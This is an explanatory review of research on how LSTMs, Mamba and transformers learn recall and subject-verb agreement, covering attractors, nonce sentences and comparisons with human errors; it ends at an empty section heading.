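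*A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) analyses "saturated" networks, idealised ones whose gates are always exactly 0 or 1. The memory of a saturated LSTM grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough for a counter. Keeping half the input takes memory proportional to the length, so a saturated LSTM can't recall the middle word at every input length. Trained LSTMs are not fully saturated, and the theory doesn't rule out success at 300 words. An experimenter could avoid the memory problem by starting each input with its length. The network would then need to store only a count and one word, and using inputs of mixed lengths would show whether it had learned to halve the number.

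Later length tests are consistent with this. In 2026, *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* compared LSTMs with other networks on fifteen tasks, using short strings for training and much longer ones for testing. Nineteen of the LSTM training runs fitted the short strings, and twelve of those also succeeded on the longer ones, all on tasks that need only a fixed number of states. No LSTM solved string reversal or duplication, which, like finding a true middle, requires remembering much of the input.

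### Recall in later recurrent models

If the fixed-position task needs only about 21 bits, a lack of storage probably didn't cause the failures in the 2018 study. Even 50 units can hold one word and a count, as the 50-unit network trained on English did with inputs of 160 words. Research on Mamba, a family of recurrent language models that also have a fixed-size memory, clarifies the role of storage.

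Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, studied a task in which the model reads pairs such as "A 6 B 3 C 7" and then has to give the number paired with a given letter. They found that Mamba compresses each item into a short list of numbers, chosen so that different items rarely interfere, and adds all the pairs together in its memory. The memory it needs grows in proportion to the number of pairs, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so recalling a single word from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes little memory.

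Training can fail even when a network has enough capacity for the task. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) trained more than 3,000 networks on a similar pairs task and on copying. Transformers succeeded over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly in a narrow window, which earlier researchers had partly missed because they tried too few values. With the right rate, Mamba solved inputs much longer than the size of its hidden state, although earlier work had taken that size to be roughly the limit. This makes it more plausible that the learning rate contributed to the failures on uniform data in the 2018 study. Okpekpe and Orvieto also found that wider recurrent networks do better. The middle-word LSTMs likewise did better with more units, except on uniform data.

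A network that stores words by position should store all words equally well, and the 100-unit LSTM did recall rare words perfectly. General language models retain some kinds of words better than others. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, trained a decoder to reconstruct texts from Mamba's memory of them. On 256-token passages of news, the smallest model's reconstructions left out 50.8 percent of numbers, more than any other part of speech, and those of a model about ten times larger left out 22.7 percent. Kinds of words that were rarer in Mamba's training text tended to be left out more often. The decoder may cause some of this loss, because it started as a copy of the same pretrained model and so may favour common words.

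Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) ran the missing causal test on a different recall task. In *Beyond State Capacity*, they gave Mamba-2 models a name, then a phonebook, and asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the models could have stored only that person's number, but accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

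Yarden and colleagues then ran the model on the phonebook without the marker, but replaced the gate values at the ten digits of the correct number with those from the marked version. Accuracy rose almost to the marked level. The reverse swap lowered it to the unmarked level. Multiplying the original gate values by a constant brought accuracy close to 100 percent, and shrinking them brought it close to zero. In these models, the gates at those ten digits largely determine whether recall succeeds. An equivalent experiment on the LSTM would swap the storing cells' gate values at word 151 with those at another word.

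The same experiments clearly show that a probe can detect information before it affects the gates. A Mamba layer computes its gates only from its current input, so earlier layers must carry information about the requested name into that input. Without the marker, a probe couldn't reliably tell the right entry from the others until nearly ten layers in, and the gates didn't reflect the difference until several layers later. In some of the layers that mattered most for recall, the probe could identify the right entry perfectly, while its gate values were still similar to those of the other entries.

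## Subject-verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences

The surface patterns of English helped the network learn the rule in the middle-word task. In subject-verb agreement, a network can use a surface pattern, such as the number of the nearest noun, instead of learning the rule. Linzen and colleagues measured how much an LSTM trained on ordinary text learns beyond such patterns.

"Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies" (Linzen et al., 2016) took sentences from Wikipedia, cut each one off just before a present-tense verb, and trained a network to predict whether that verb was singular or plural. The verb's form supplies the answer, so nobody had to mark the subjects. This gave about 1.35 million examples. Only 9 percent were used for training, and 90 percent were kept for testing so that rare constructions would appear often enough to measure.

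The LSTM had 50 hidden units, followed by a classifier that predicted whether the verb was singular or plural. Linzen and colleagues compared it with two noun-only baselines. One saw only common nouns such as "dogs", and the other also saw pronouns and names. Both baselines would reduce "The keys to the cabinet" to "keys cabinet", losing the "to" that shows the cabinet belongs to a smaller phrase.

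The full network was wrong on 0.83 percent of the test sentences, and the baselines on 4.2 percent (common nouns) and 4.5 percent (all nouns). The full network made roughly a fifth as many errors as the baselines, so it must have used the other words.

### Attractors

*LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) reports how many attractors the sentences in the same test set contain. Of the 1.21 million sentences, 94.7 percent have no attractor, 4.3 percent have one, and only 561 sentences have four. A rule that failed on all the sentences with attractors, and only those, would still be right 94.7 percent of the time.

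When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, Linzen's network had an error rate of 6.5 percent with singular subjects and 5.4 percent with plural ones. A rule of agreeing with the nearest noun would get all of these sentences wrong, so the network had learned something better. The common-nouns baseline had an error rate of 46.4 percent, and the all-nouns baseline 40 percent. Both still did better than the nearest-noun rule, which suggests that the order of the nouns carries some information about which one is the subject.

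Errors increased with the number of attractors. With four attractors and no other nouns between the subject and the verb, the full network had an error rate of 17.6 percent, while the baselines had error rates of up to 84 percent.

Nouns between the subject and the verb seem to cause more of the network's errors than the distance between them does. When no noun intervened, the error rate hardly rose as the distance grew to 15 words.

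Linzen and colleagues trained another network only on sentences with at least one intervening noun, which lowered the error rate on sentences with one attractor from 4.1 to 3.0 percent. A similar change to the training data slightly increased errors in a network that learned to judge whole sentences as grammatical or not, so the evidence for a benefit is tentative.

### Which cues the network used

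The network made more errors when a relative clause separated the subject from the verb, especially if the clause omitted the optional "that". In "The landmarks that this article lists here are", the relative clause runs from "that" to "here" and contains an attractor, "article". The error rate was 9.9 percent on sentences like this and 25 percent on those without "that", compared with 3.2 percent on sentences with one attractor and no relative clause.

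The phrase structure is the same with and without "that". A reader can still recognise the clause because two noun phrases in a row, "The landmarks this article", usually mean that a new clause has begun. The network made much less use of this evidence than of the function word itself. (Function words are the small grammatical words such as "that", "of" and "the".)

The network could use the word "that" to determine agreement, at least in short sentences. After "The toys of the boy" the next verb agrees with "toys", but after "The toys that the boy" it agrees with "boy", even though the nouns and their order are the same. Linzen and colleagues tested 40 beginnings of each type, and the network got all of the "of" type and 37 of the "that" type right. It failed on a longer beginning, "The houses that the man from the office across the street", where the verb should agree with "man". Its prediction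 was right just after "man" but went wrong as more words followed.

The researchers also read 200 of the 8,890 cases that most of their 20 training runs got wrong. Many were plain attractor errors. In others, the network had trouble with noun compounds. For "Conservation refugees live", it predicted a singular verb, although "refugees" is both the subject and the nearest noun. The nearest-noun rule would have given the correct plural, so the network must have been using something else, perhaps the first noun.

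The network also made errors on sentences with verbs that look like plural nouns. In "The ship that the player drives has", both nouns are singular, yet the network predicted a plural verb, possibly because "drives" can also be a plural noun.

Linzen and colleagues limited the network's vocabulary to 10,000 words and replaced all rarer words with part-of-speech tags, which distinguish singular nouns from plural ones. This affected 9.6 percent of all words and 7.1 percent of the subjects. For those subjects, the network could get the number from the tag and didn't have to learn it from how the word is used. The tags don't show which noun is the subject, so they can't explain the good results with attractors, but they do remove errors that a network would otherwise make on rare nouns.

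### Learning from word prediction alone

The network also had the advantage of being trained only to predict verb number. A language model isn't trained specifically on agreement, and most of the words it predicts have nothing to do with it. Linzen and colleagues therefore trained a 50-unit LSTM to predict the next word, and tested it by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two forms of each verb, such as "write" and "writes".

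This language model had an error rate of 6.78 percent, eight times that of the network trained on verb number and higher than those of the noun-only baselines. On a sample of sentences with one attractor, its error rate was 32.6 percent. With four attractors, the rate exceeded the 50 percent expected from random guessing, so the attractors were biasing its predictions towards the wrong verb form.

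Attractors account for only a minority of the model's errors. If the error rates in that sample hold for the whole test set, sentences with attractors contribute about 2 of the 6.78 percentage points of error. The rest come from sentences without attractors, on which the model must have been wrong about 5 percent of the time.

The researchers also tested a far larger LSTM language model from Google, in case 50 units were too few to predict 10,000 different words and also keep track of subjects. This model had two layers of 8,192 units and was trained on a billion words. Its error rate was still 28.5 percent with one attractor, and with four it did worse than always answering "singular". They concluded that an LSTM needs more direct training than word prediction to learn agreement.

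### A tuned language model does much better

Kuncoro and colleagues repeated the language-model experiment with the same Wikipedia data and test, and reached the opposite conclusion. The table gives error rates in percent. The figures for two to four attractors in the first row are approximate, because Kuncoro's team read them off a chart.

| Language model | No attractor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
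| 50 units, Linzen and colleagues | about 5 (estimate above) | 32.6 | 50 | 65 | 70 |
| 50 units, Kuncoro and colleagues | 2.4 | 8.0 | 15.7 | 26.1 | 34.65 |
| 150 units | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 14.3 | 17.6 |
| 250 units | 1.4 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 9.7 | 13.9 |
| 350 units | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 13.8 |
| Google's model, run again | 2.8 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 21.8 | 20.0 |
| 1,800 units, reading letters | 1.2 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 20.4 | 27.8 |

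The 350-unit model had an error rate of 3.0 percent with one attractor and 13.8 percent with four, lower than the 4.1 and 17.6 percent of Linzen's 50-unit network, which was trained only on verb number. At equal size, direct training still did better, as the new 50-unit language model had an error rate of 8.0 percent with one attractor.

Capacity, meaning the size of the network, accounts for less than half of the improvement in Kuncoro and colleagues' own figures, though they credit it as one reason. With one attractor, the error rate fell from 32.6 to 8.0 percent between two models that both had 50 units, and increasing the size to 350 units lowered it only to 3.0 percent. Kuncoro's team searched systematically for good training settings, such as the learning rate, whereas Linzen's team trained its language model only once. Size matters more when there are several attractors, but increasing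 it beyond 250 units makes hardly any difference.

The two results for Google's model are harder to reconcile. Both teams tested the same published network on 500 sentences for each number of attractors, but with one attractor, one team found an error rate of 28.5 percent and the other found 8.0 percent. The gap is too large to be chance in samples of this size, and Kuncoro and colleagues do not explain it. This discrepancy removes the main evidence that a bigger language model would not help.

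The model in the last row takes letters as input, so it can detect the "s" at the end of most English plurals. It did best of all the models on sentences without attractors. On sentences with several attractors, it did much worse than the larger word-based models, probably because a subject ten words back is about fifty letters back.

### A network that builds phrases

Kuncoro and colleagues also tested a recurrent neural network grammar, a language model that builds the phrase structure of a sentence as it goes. For "The flowers in the vase are", it opens a noun phrase on a stack and adds words to it. Once the phrase is complete, it replaces the pieces on the stack with a single list of numbers. When it gets to the verb, "the flowers in the vase" is one item, so "vase" no longer stands between the subject and the verb.

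Over ten training runs, this model had an average error rate of 7.8 percent with three attractors and 8.9 percent with four, compared with 9.6 and 14.1 percent for the best ordinary LSTMs. With one attractor or none, its error rate was slightly higher than theirs.

In a control experiment, the researchers gave an ordinary LSTM the same phrase structures, written out as a sequence of brackets and words. It did no better than an LSTM that saw only the words, so the improvement depended on merging each finished phrase into one item, not just on having information about phrases.

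The phrase structures came from a separate parser that had seen the whole sentence, including words after the verb that might have revealed whether the verb should be singular or plural. Errors with four attractors fell further, to 7.1 percent, when the structures were built only from the words up to the verb. The ordinary LSTM still predicted text better, with a perplexity of 72.6 against 77.9, so average success at predicting words is a poor guide to whether a model gets agreement right.

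### What extra capacity settles

The 350-unit LSTM, trained only to predict words, avoided the nearest-noun error in 97 percent of sentences with one attractor, but this result does not show that it learned the rule that a verb agrees with its subject.

In many of the test sentences, such as "The roses in the vase by the door are", the first-noun rule also gives the right answer, no matter how many attractors follow. Only sentences with a misleading noun before the subject can rule out that the LSTM is using this rule.

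*Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen, 2019) tested subject-verb agreement in 125 LSTM language models, which had 100 to 1,600 units in each of two layers and were trained on 2 to 80 million words. When the subject and verb were adjacent, all models trained on at least 10 million words were right more than 99 percent of the time. In phrases like "the movies the security guard has", where the verb agrees with the nearest noun, accuracy levelled off at around 70 percent, whatever the size of the network. Always choosing the verb form that matches the nearest noun would have been right 100 percent of the time. The models seem to have kept treating "movies" as the subject because there was no "that" to signal a new clause, which is the same reliance on function words found in 2016.

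The models also had trouble with "the authors laugh and have books", which contains no misleading noun. They did better when more words separated the two verbs, as in "the authors know many different languages and have books". A network that applied the subject rule should do at least as well on the shorter sentence. Van Schijndel and colleagues found no overall improvement beyond 400 units per layer, which agrees well with Kuncoro's table, where results level off between 250 and 350 units.

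An LSTM that applies a fixed rule but has an imperfect memory could make some of these errors, and so could one that relies on a mixture of cues. The error rate rises steadily from 1.3 percent with no attractors to 13.8 percent with four, which fits both accounts.

### Common verb forms

Language models choose between two words, such as "write" and "writes", and one is usually more common. This difference in frequency is a surface cue that doesn't exist when a network only has to answer "singular" or "plural". It may explain some of the errors that Linzen's language model made in sentences without attractors.

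Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, studied subject-verb agreement in BERT, an early Google transformer that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. They trained it from scratch on Wikipedia so they knew exactly how often it had seen each word. Its error rate was 3.3 percent when the subject and verb had occurred together in training and 8.8 percent when they had not. A model that had only memorised pairs would have been wrong half the time on new pairs, so BERT had learned something more general.

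Frequency still had a large effect. On grammatical but meaningless sentences, BERT had an error rate of 2.2 percent when the right verb form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5 percent when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common as the right one.

Wei and colleagues tested whether frequency caused the errors by removing every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from BERT's training data, then putting back controlled numbers of those sentences. In one set of models, the singular and plural forms were equally common, and errors fell steadily as both rose from 1 to 10,000 occurrences. In another, the right form stayed at 100 or 1,000 occurrences while the wrong form varied, and errors became more frequent as the wrong form became more common.

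Probes suggest that rare verbs and outnumbered verb forms pose different problems for BERT. When a verb was rare, a probe often could not determine from BERT's internal state whether the form was singular or plural, so BERT had apparently not learned its number. Linzen's part-of-speech tags prevented much of this difficulty for the LSTM. When a verb form was only less common than its singular or plural counterpart, the probe identified its number as well as before, but BERT still preferred the more common form. The experiment does not show whether frequency overrode an agreement rule or BERT had no such rule for these verbs.

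The frequency of the subject does not seem to matter. In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) found that some nouns are consistently easier than others across several models, but that this is unrelated to how common the nouns are, even though their frequencies span four orders of magnitude. One likely reason is that the test compares the probabilities of two verb forms for the same noun.

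### The order in which models learn the cues

More recent experiments follow agreement through training and show that the cues appear one after another. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested Pythia transformers of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. Pythia's developers saved copies of the models at many points during training.

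At first the models preferred whichever verb form was more common. "Is" occurs about 2.1 billion times in the training text and "are" about 0.8 billion, so with this verb the models were right on nearly all singular subjects and wrong on nearly all plural ones. For most other verbs the plural is more common ("know" occurs 12 times as often as "knows"), and the models initially preferred the plural.

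Between about steps 128 and 512 of training, the noun just before the verb began to affect the LSTM's predictions. Accuracy rose sharply on sentences like "The keys to the cabinets are" and fell sharply on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is". After that, accuracy rose on all types of sentence. The average over all types hides much of this because the gains and losses partly cancel.

Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models were moving from single-word frequencies to 2-grams and then to longer n-grams. Results for verbs like "admires" support this idea. The models process "admires" as two pieces and "admire" as one, so linking the singular ending to the noun before it requires looking back two places instead of one, and the nearest-noun stage came later for such verbs. The analysis was exploratory and covers only English sentences with attractors in prepositional phrases.

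The middle-word LSTM seems to have dropped its early cue once it learned its rule, but in agreement the attractor's influence never quite disappears. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed a Pythia model with a billion parameters over 143,000 training steps. A pair such as "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are" counted as correct only if the model got both right. Accuracy was 99.0 percent by step 2,000 and 94.8 percent at the end, and the remaining errors all involved an attractor. Over the same period, different parts of the network came to carry the subject's number to the verb, so a model can change its method while its accuracy stays fairly stable.

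Larger transformers also respond to attractors. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) tested eleven models of up to 4 billion parameters on sentences like "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were". In all eleven, the wrong verb was more probable after "posters" than after "poster", by a factor of about five on average. An adverb separates the attractor from the verb, so 2-grams can't explain the effect. But the right verb was still usually more probable than the wrong one, by a factor of roughly 30.

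### Word pairings that point to the subject

It is puzzling that models learn anything close to the subject rule if most sentences also fit the nearest-noun rule. The few sentences with attractors help, but *Collocational bootstrapping* (Hobbs and McCoy, 2026) shows that they may not be necessary. In "the dog on the couch barks", a learner could connect "barks" with "dog" because dogs bark and couches don't. After many such cases, it could learn where the noun that the verb agrees with usually appears.

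They tested the idea on small transformers and an artificial language of 40 nouns and 40 verbs. The nouns in each training sentence were either all singular or all plural, so the subject, the first noun and the noun nearest the verb always matched the same verb form. The test used sentences such as "By the protectors the trader by the teachers trades", in which the subject is singular but the first noun and the noun nearest the verb are plural.

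The experimenters varied only how predictable the subject was from the verb, using an exponent α like the one that controlled how often each person appeared in the invented biographies. With α = 0, a verb's 30 possible subjects were equally common, nothing distinguished the subject from the other nouns, and the models did not reliably learn the subject rule. The models also failed when α was very high, because memorising a few pairs was then enough. They did best at α = 1.4, where a verb's most common subject accounts for about 40 percent of the cases.

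Here a surface regularity led models to the intended rule even though no training sentence distinguished that rule from the alternatives. Hobbs and McCoy found similar levels of predictability in speech to children, but they have not shown that LSTMs trained on Wikipedia learn agreement this way.

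## Agreement in nonsense sentences, and errors compared with people's

A network can choose the right verb in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" by associating dogs with barking, without using the sentence's grammar. This could explain part of the LSTMs' accuracy on Wikipedia, where nearly every test sentence makes sense. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) started from this example and tested LSTMs on nonsense sentences.

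In *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement*, Bernardy and Lappin (2017) repeated the verb-number task on about 24 million examples and varied how many different words the network could see. One version kept only the 100 most common words and replaced all the others with part-of-speech tags. The tags showed whether a noun or verb was singular or plural, so little remained of each sentence except its grammatical structure. Accuracy fell, although Bernardy and Lappin had expected this change to make the rule easier to learn. The LSTM improved when they raised the vocabulary from 10,000 to 100,000 words.

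They offer two explanations. The network may gradually learn grammatical patterns from the contexts each word occurs in, so more words give it more to learn from. Or it may use the meanings of words to choose the verb form, as in the example of the dogs. The tags also discard some grammar, which could explain part of the fall. For instance, "knows" and "sleeps" get the same tag, although only "knows" can introduce a clause.

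The two explanations predict different results on nonsense sentences. If word knowledge only helps the network learn the agreement rule, as in the artificial language of Hobbs and McCoy, a trained network should choose the right verb form even when the words don't belong together. If the network still needs word knowledge to choose the verb form, it should fail.

### How to make a nonce sentence

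Gulordava and colleagues took their sentences from treebanks, which are texts marked with the grammatical relations between words. They searched Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian treebanks for pairs of words that always agree in number, such as a subject and its verb, with at least three words in between. They then grouped the results into constructions by part-of-speech sequence. "The girl the boys like is", for example, belongs to the noun-verb-verb construction. They found only two constructions in English, compared with eight in Italian, 18 in Hebrew and 21 in Russian, because English marks number on few kinds of words.

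A program then made nine nonce versions of each sentence by swapping its content words for random ones of the same class and form.

| Original | It | presents | the | case | for | marriage | equality | and | states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | It | stays | the | shuttle | for | honesty | insurance | and | finds |

The network processes the sentence through "and", and passes if it then gives "finds" a higher probability than "find". Both probabilities are tiny, since the LSTMs always gave some common, plausible word a higher probability than either. The comparison can still be informative because, according to *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), if two sentences express the same message, comparing their probabilities can show which is grammatical, however unlikely the message is.

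The LSTMs were language models trained on about 80 million words of Wikipedia in each language, with no special training on agreement. The researchers trained 68 per language with different settings and averaged the results of the five that predicted new text best. They compared these averages with three baselines. The first always picks the verb form that is more common in the training text, the second is a 5-gram model based on counts, and the third is an LSTM that is given only five words at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

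| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of original sentences | 119 | 41 | 373 | 442 |
| LSTM, original | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| LSTM, nonce | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| Five-word LSTM, original | 81.8 | 70.2 | 90.9 | 91.5 |
| Five-word LSTM, nonce | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| 5-gram model, original | 63.9 | 63.4 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| 5-gram model, nonce | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |
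| More common form, nonce | 54.1 | 42.5 | 63.1 | 54.0 |

The full LSTM's accuracy was about 7 points lower on nonsense sentences in three languages, and 14 points lower in Hebrew. It stayed well above that of the 5-gram model, which did no better on these sentences than picking the more common form. Most of the LSTM's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on knowing which nouns and verbs go together in meaning. It also can't come from memorising frequent part-of-speech sequences, because even in Hebrew, where these constructions are most common, each occurs in only about 0.8 percent of sentences on average. Gulordava and colleagues "tentatively conclude" that LSTMs trained only to predict words can build abstract grammatical representations.

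They also found that the LSTMs with lower perplexity were better at agreement, with correlations from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English. Given the results of Kuncoro's phrase-building network, perplexity seems to be a useful guide to agreement only among networks of the same design.

### Cues that survive the swap

In "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and", the nouns, the pronoun "it" and the verb "stays" are all singular. A network that matched the next verb to the first noun or pronoun, the nearest noun or the previous verb would predict "finds", as it would predict "states" in the original sentence.

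Other words between the two agreeing words can also reveal the answer. One Italian test phrase is "un film inutile ma almeno festivo e giovanile" ("a useless but at least festive and youthful film"). The test is whether "giovanile" agrees with "inutile", five words back, but "festivo" is also singular and only two words back. A nonce version also has a singular adjective in the position of "festivo".

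The five-word LSTM shows how much a network can do with nearby words. Its window can hold both agreeing words only when three words separate them, the minimum in these tests. In Hebrew the average gap is 3.6 words, so at least 40 percent of the sentences must have the minimum gap. On nonce sentences, the full LSTM beat the five-word one by only about 3 points in Hebrew and Russian, compared with 7.5 in Italian and 16 in English. Most of the full LSTM's high accuracy in Hebrew and Russian therefore doesn't require a long memory.

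### Two English constructions that moved in opposite directions

English shows the largest benefit from a long memory, but it has only 41 original sentences, so each counts for 2.4 points. The 2-point spread the paper gives for the English average is the variation among five networks on the same sentences. The choice of sentences adds a standard error of about 6 points, nearly as large as the 7-point gap between original and nonce sentences.

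The average also combines two opposite results. When a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "the girl the boys like is", accuracy fell from 89.6 percent on original sentences to 68.7 percent on nonce ones. When two verbs share a subject, as in the example about marriage equality, it rose from 67.5 to 82.5 percent. (The averages imply about 25 sentences of the first kind and 16 of the second.)

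Gulordava and colleagues attribute the unexpected rise in accuracy on nonsense sentences to ambiguous originals such as "if you have any questions or need", where "needs" would also be acceptable as a noun alongside "questions". The program that generated the nonsense versions avoided words that often belong to more than one part of speech, so those versions were less ambiguous. The rise hides part of the loss in the other construction, where the error rate tripled from 10.4 to 31.3 percent.

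The languages differ greatly on subject-verb agreement across a clause, the case that most needs phrase structure. With nonsense sentences, Italian accuracy only fell from 93.3 to 92.5 percent, while Hebrew accuracy fell from 86.7 to 65.7 percent, much as it did in English. Gulordava and colleagues suggest that English has too few endings and too many ambiguous words to push a language model towards tracking structure. That can't explain the drop in Hebrew, which has many endings. They suspect that some frequent Hebrew constructions have a second reading that allows the other verb form.

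The swap can also damage the grammar because it ignores whether a verb takes an object, which is how it produced "it stays the shuttle". In "the girl the boys like", the missing object of "like" helps to show that "the boys like" describes the girl. If the program replaces "like" with "sleep", this grammatical cue disappears, so the loss of meaning may not be the only reason a network fails on the result.

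### The same Italian sentences, tested on people

Gulordava and colleagues gave all 119 Italian sentences and their 1,071 nonce versions to Italian speakers online, who read each sentence up to the word being tested and chose between its singular and plural forms. The researchers mixed in an equal number of other sentences to make the purpose less obvious, and collected an average of 9.5 judgements per item. The table gives accuracy in percent, overall and for three of the eight constructions.

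| | People, original | LSTM, original | People, nonce | LSTM, nonce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All constructions | 94.5 | 92.1 | 88.4 | 85.5 |
| Subject, clause, verb | 97.0 | 93.3 | 92.3 | 92.5 |
| Verb, object, second verb | 94.0 | 83.3 | 86.8 | 78.5 |
| Noun, prepositional phrase, participle | 87.1 | 77.8 | 73.4 | 71.1 |

People's accuracy was 6.1 points lower on nonsense sentences, and the LSTM's was 6.6 points lower. People were also more likely to choose the correct form in sentences where the LSTM favoured it more strongly, and both did worse as the number of attractors grew.

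Some of this similarity comes from the test items. In the nonce phrase "orto di regolamenti davvero pedonale" ("truly pedestrian orchard of rules"), both people and the LSTM preferred the plural "pedonali". The plural makes the adjective describe the rules instead of the orchard, which is also grammatical in Italian. The scoring counts it as an error only because the original sentence had a different structure.

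### Similar error rates, different errors

Two learners can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, compared the mistakes directly, using sentence beginnings from an older psychology experiment:

- The demo tape from the popular rock singers
- The demo tape that promoted the rock singers

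In one experiment, 384 people chose between "is" and "are", and LSTMs trained only to predict whether a verb is singular or plural were tested on the same items. Both made more errors when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, meaning that it differed in number from the subject. Both also made more errors with a singular subject and plural attractor than the other way round. But people made slightly fewer errors when the attractor was in a relative clause ("that promoted the rock singers") than when it was in a prepositional phrase, while the LSTMs made far more. On relative clauses with a singular subject and plural attractor, LSTMs with 1,000 units were wrong 24 percent of the time and people 22.6 percent, so the two would have looked alike on these items alone.

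People also made about 7 percent errors when there was no attractor, which Linzen and Leonard attributed to lapses of attention. After the researchers set aside five items, mostly ones with rare words, the LSTMs made no such errors. Average human accuracy therefore understates people's knowledge of the rule, and a network with the same accuracy may know the rule less well than people do.

The LSTMs' trouble with relative clauses came from a surface cue, the number of words since "that". Linzen and Leonard showed this with a series of beginnings:

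- The lion that the tigers
- The lion that the hungry tigers
- The lion that the extremely hungry tigers

The next verb should agree with "tigers", which is always the last word. Yet the longer the clause grew, the more often the LSTMs wrongly chose a verb that agrees with "lion". The researchers then added "ate", which completes the clause, so the next verb should agree with "lion". In this case, errors fell as the clause grew longer. Both results are consistent with a network that has learned that relative clauses are usually short, so that each added word makes it treat the clause as more likely to have ended. The same tendency would explain why the 2016 network went wrong on "The houses that the man from the office across the street" only after several more words had followed "man".

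A second experiment used "The bird that ate the worms near the trees". For people, it made no significant difference whether "trees" was singular or plural. Plural "trees" also had no effect on the LSTMs when "worm" was singular, but they made more errors when both "worms" and "trees" were plural than when only "worms" was. The LSTMs' error rate more than doubled in the reversed version, "the bird near the trees that eats the worms", where the relative clause is next to the verb.

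### Networks that predict words

These LSTMs were trained only on verb number, so they are a poor comparison for people, who have to learn the whole language. In *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, Arehalli and Linzen (2024) therefore trained LSTM language models on Gulordava's English Wikipedia text and a million words of news, and compared them with people in six experiments.

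In the demo-tape experiment, people made errors less than 15 percent of the time in every condition, while the LSTMs were often wrong more than half the time when there was an attractor. Gulordava and colleagues got much better results from the same kind of network trained on largely the same text. The difference is partly due to scoring. Gulordava and colleagues count an answer as right whenever the correct form is more probable, whereas Arehalli and Linzen count a 60 percent preference for the correct form as a 40 percent error rate. But scoring alone can't explain error rates above 50 percent, which require the wrong form to be more probable in at least some sentences. The demo-tape items also put the attractor right before the verb.

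The extra difficulty with relative clauses depended on the training text. LSTMs trained on the news text alone had more trouble with relative clauses than with prepositional phrases, as in 2018, but those trained on Wikipedia showed no difference. Neither group showed the human pattern.

Another experiment used sentence beginnings such as "The threat to the presidents of the company". "Company" is closer to the verb in word order, but "presidents" is closer in the phrase structure, because "of the company" is part of the phrase that "presidents" heads. Plural "presidents" caused more agreement errors in people than plural "companies" did. The LSTMs showed the reverse pattern, even after extra training on grammatical labels. GPT-2 showed the same pattern as people, and its error rates were about as low as theirs, but in the demo-tape experiment it showed no difference between the two kinds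 of phrase.

Models still differ from people on relative clauses. von der Malsburg and Padó compared eleven transformers with human reading times, assuming that people read less probable words more slowly. Human readers show the attraction effect reliably only when the subject is singular and the verb is wrong, as in "The slogan on the posters were". The transformers largely showed the same pattern with prepositional phrases, although most also showed a small effect with plural subjects. None of the eleven reproduced the human pattern with relative clauses, as in "The marines who the officer want to promote". Ten found the correct verb "want" more probable after "The marine who the officers" than after "The marines who the officers". No theory of attraction predicts this, since a singular noun should, if anything, make a plural verb harder to process.

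Von der Malsburg and Padó raise the possibility that transformers show attraction only because their training texts contain people's attraction errors. If so, the models would match human readers on prepositional phrases by imitation, and the match would be little evidence of how either processes a sentence.

### Nonsense is harder for people too

Meaning affects people's agreement too. In one experiment that Arehalli and Linzen simulated with LSTMs, people chose a plural verb more often after "The gang on the motorcycles", where each member has a motorcycle, than after "The gang near the motorcycles". The LSTMs did not reproduce this difference.

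Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, tested people and BERT on nine English constructions, from "The author laughs" to "The author the mechanics like smiles". Each construction had 30 meaningful and 30 meaningless sentences, and the analysis covers 270 participants. People did worse on meaningless sentences in every construction except the simplest, and the drop tended to be largest when there was an attractor. With attractors, BERT's drop was generally larger than people's.

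The constructions that were hard for people were mostly hard for BERT too, with an R² of 0.61 on meaningful sentences and 0.65 on meaningless ones. This is modest evidence that they process sentences in a similar way, since there were only nine constructions and attractors led both to make more errors. BERT had trouble mainly with attractors. People also struggled with nonsense versions of complicated sentences that had no attractor, such as "The mechanics said the author laughs".

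A drop in accuracy on nonsense sentences is weak evidence that a network hasn't learned the agreement rule, because people who know the rule also do worse on them. The evidence is stronger when the network's drop is clearly larger than people's, as BERT's was with attractors. No comparable human figures exist for Gulordava's English and Hebrew sentences, where the LSTM's accuracy dropped about 21 points for agreement across a clause.

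### Rare words in current models

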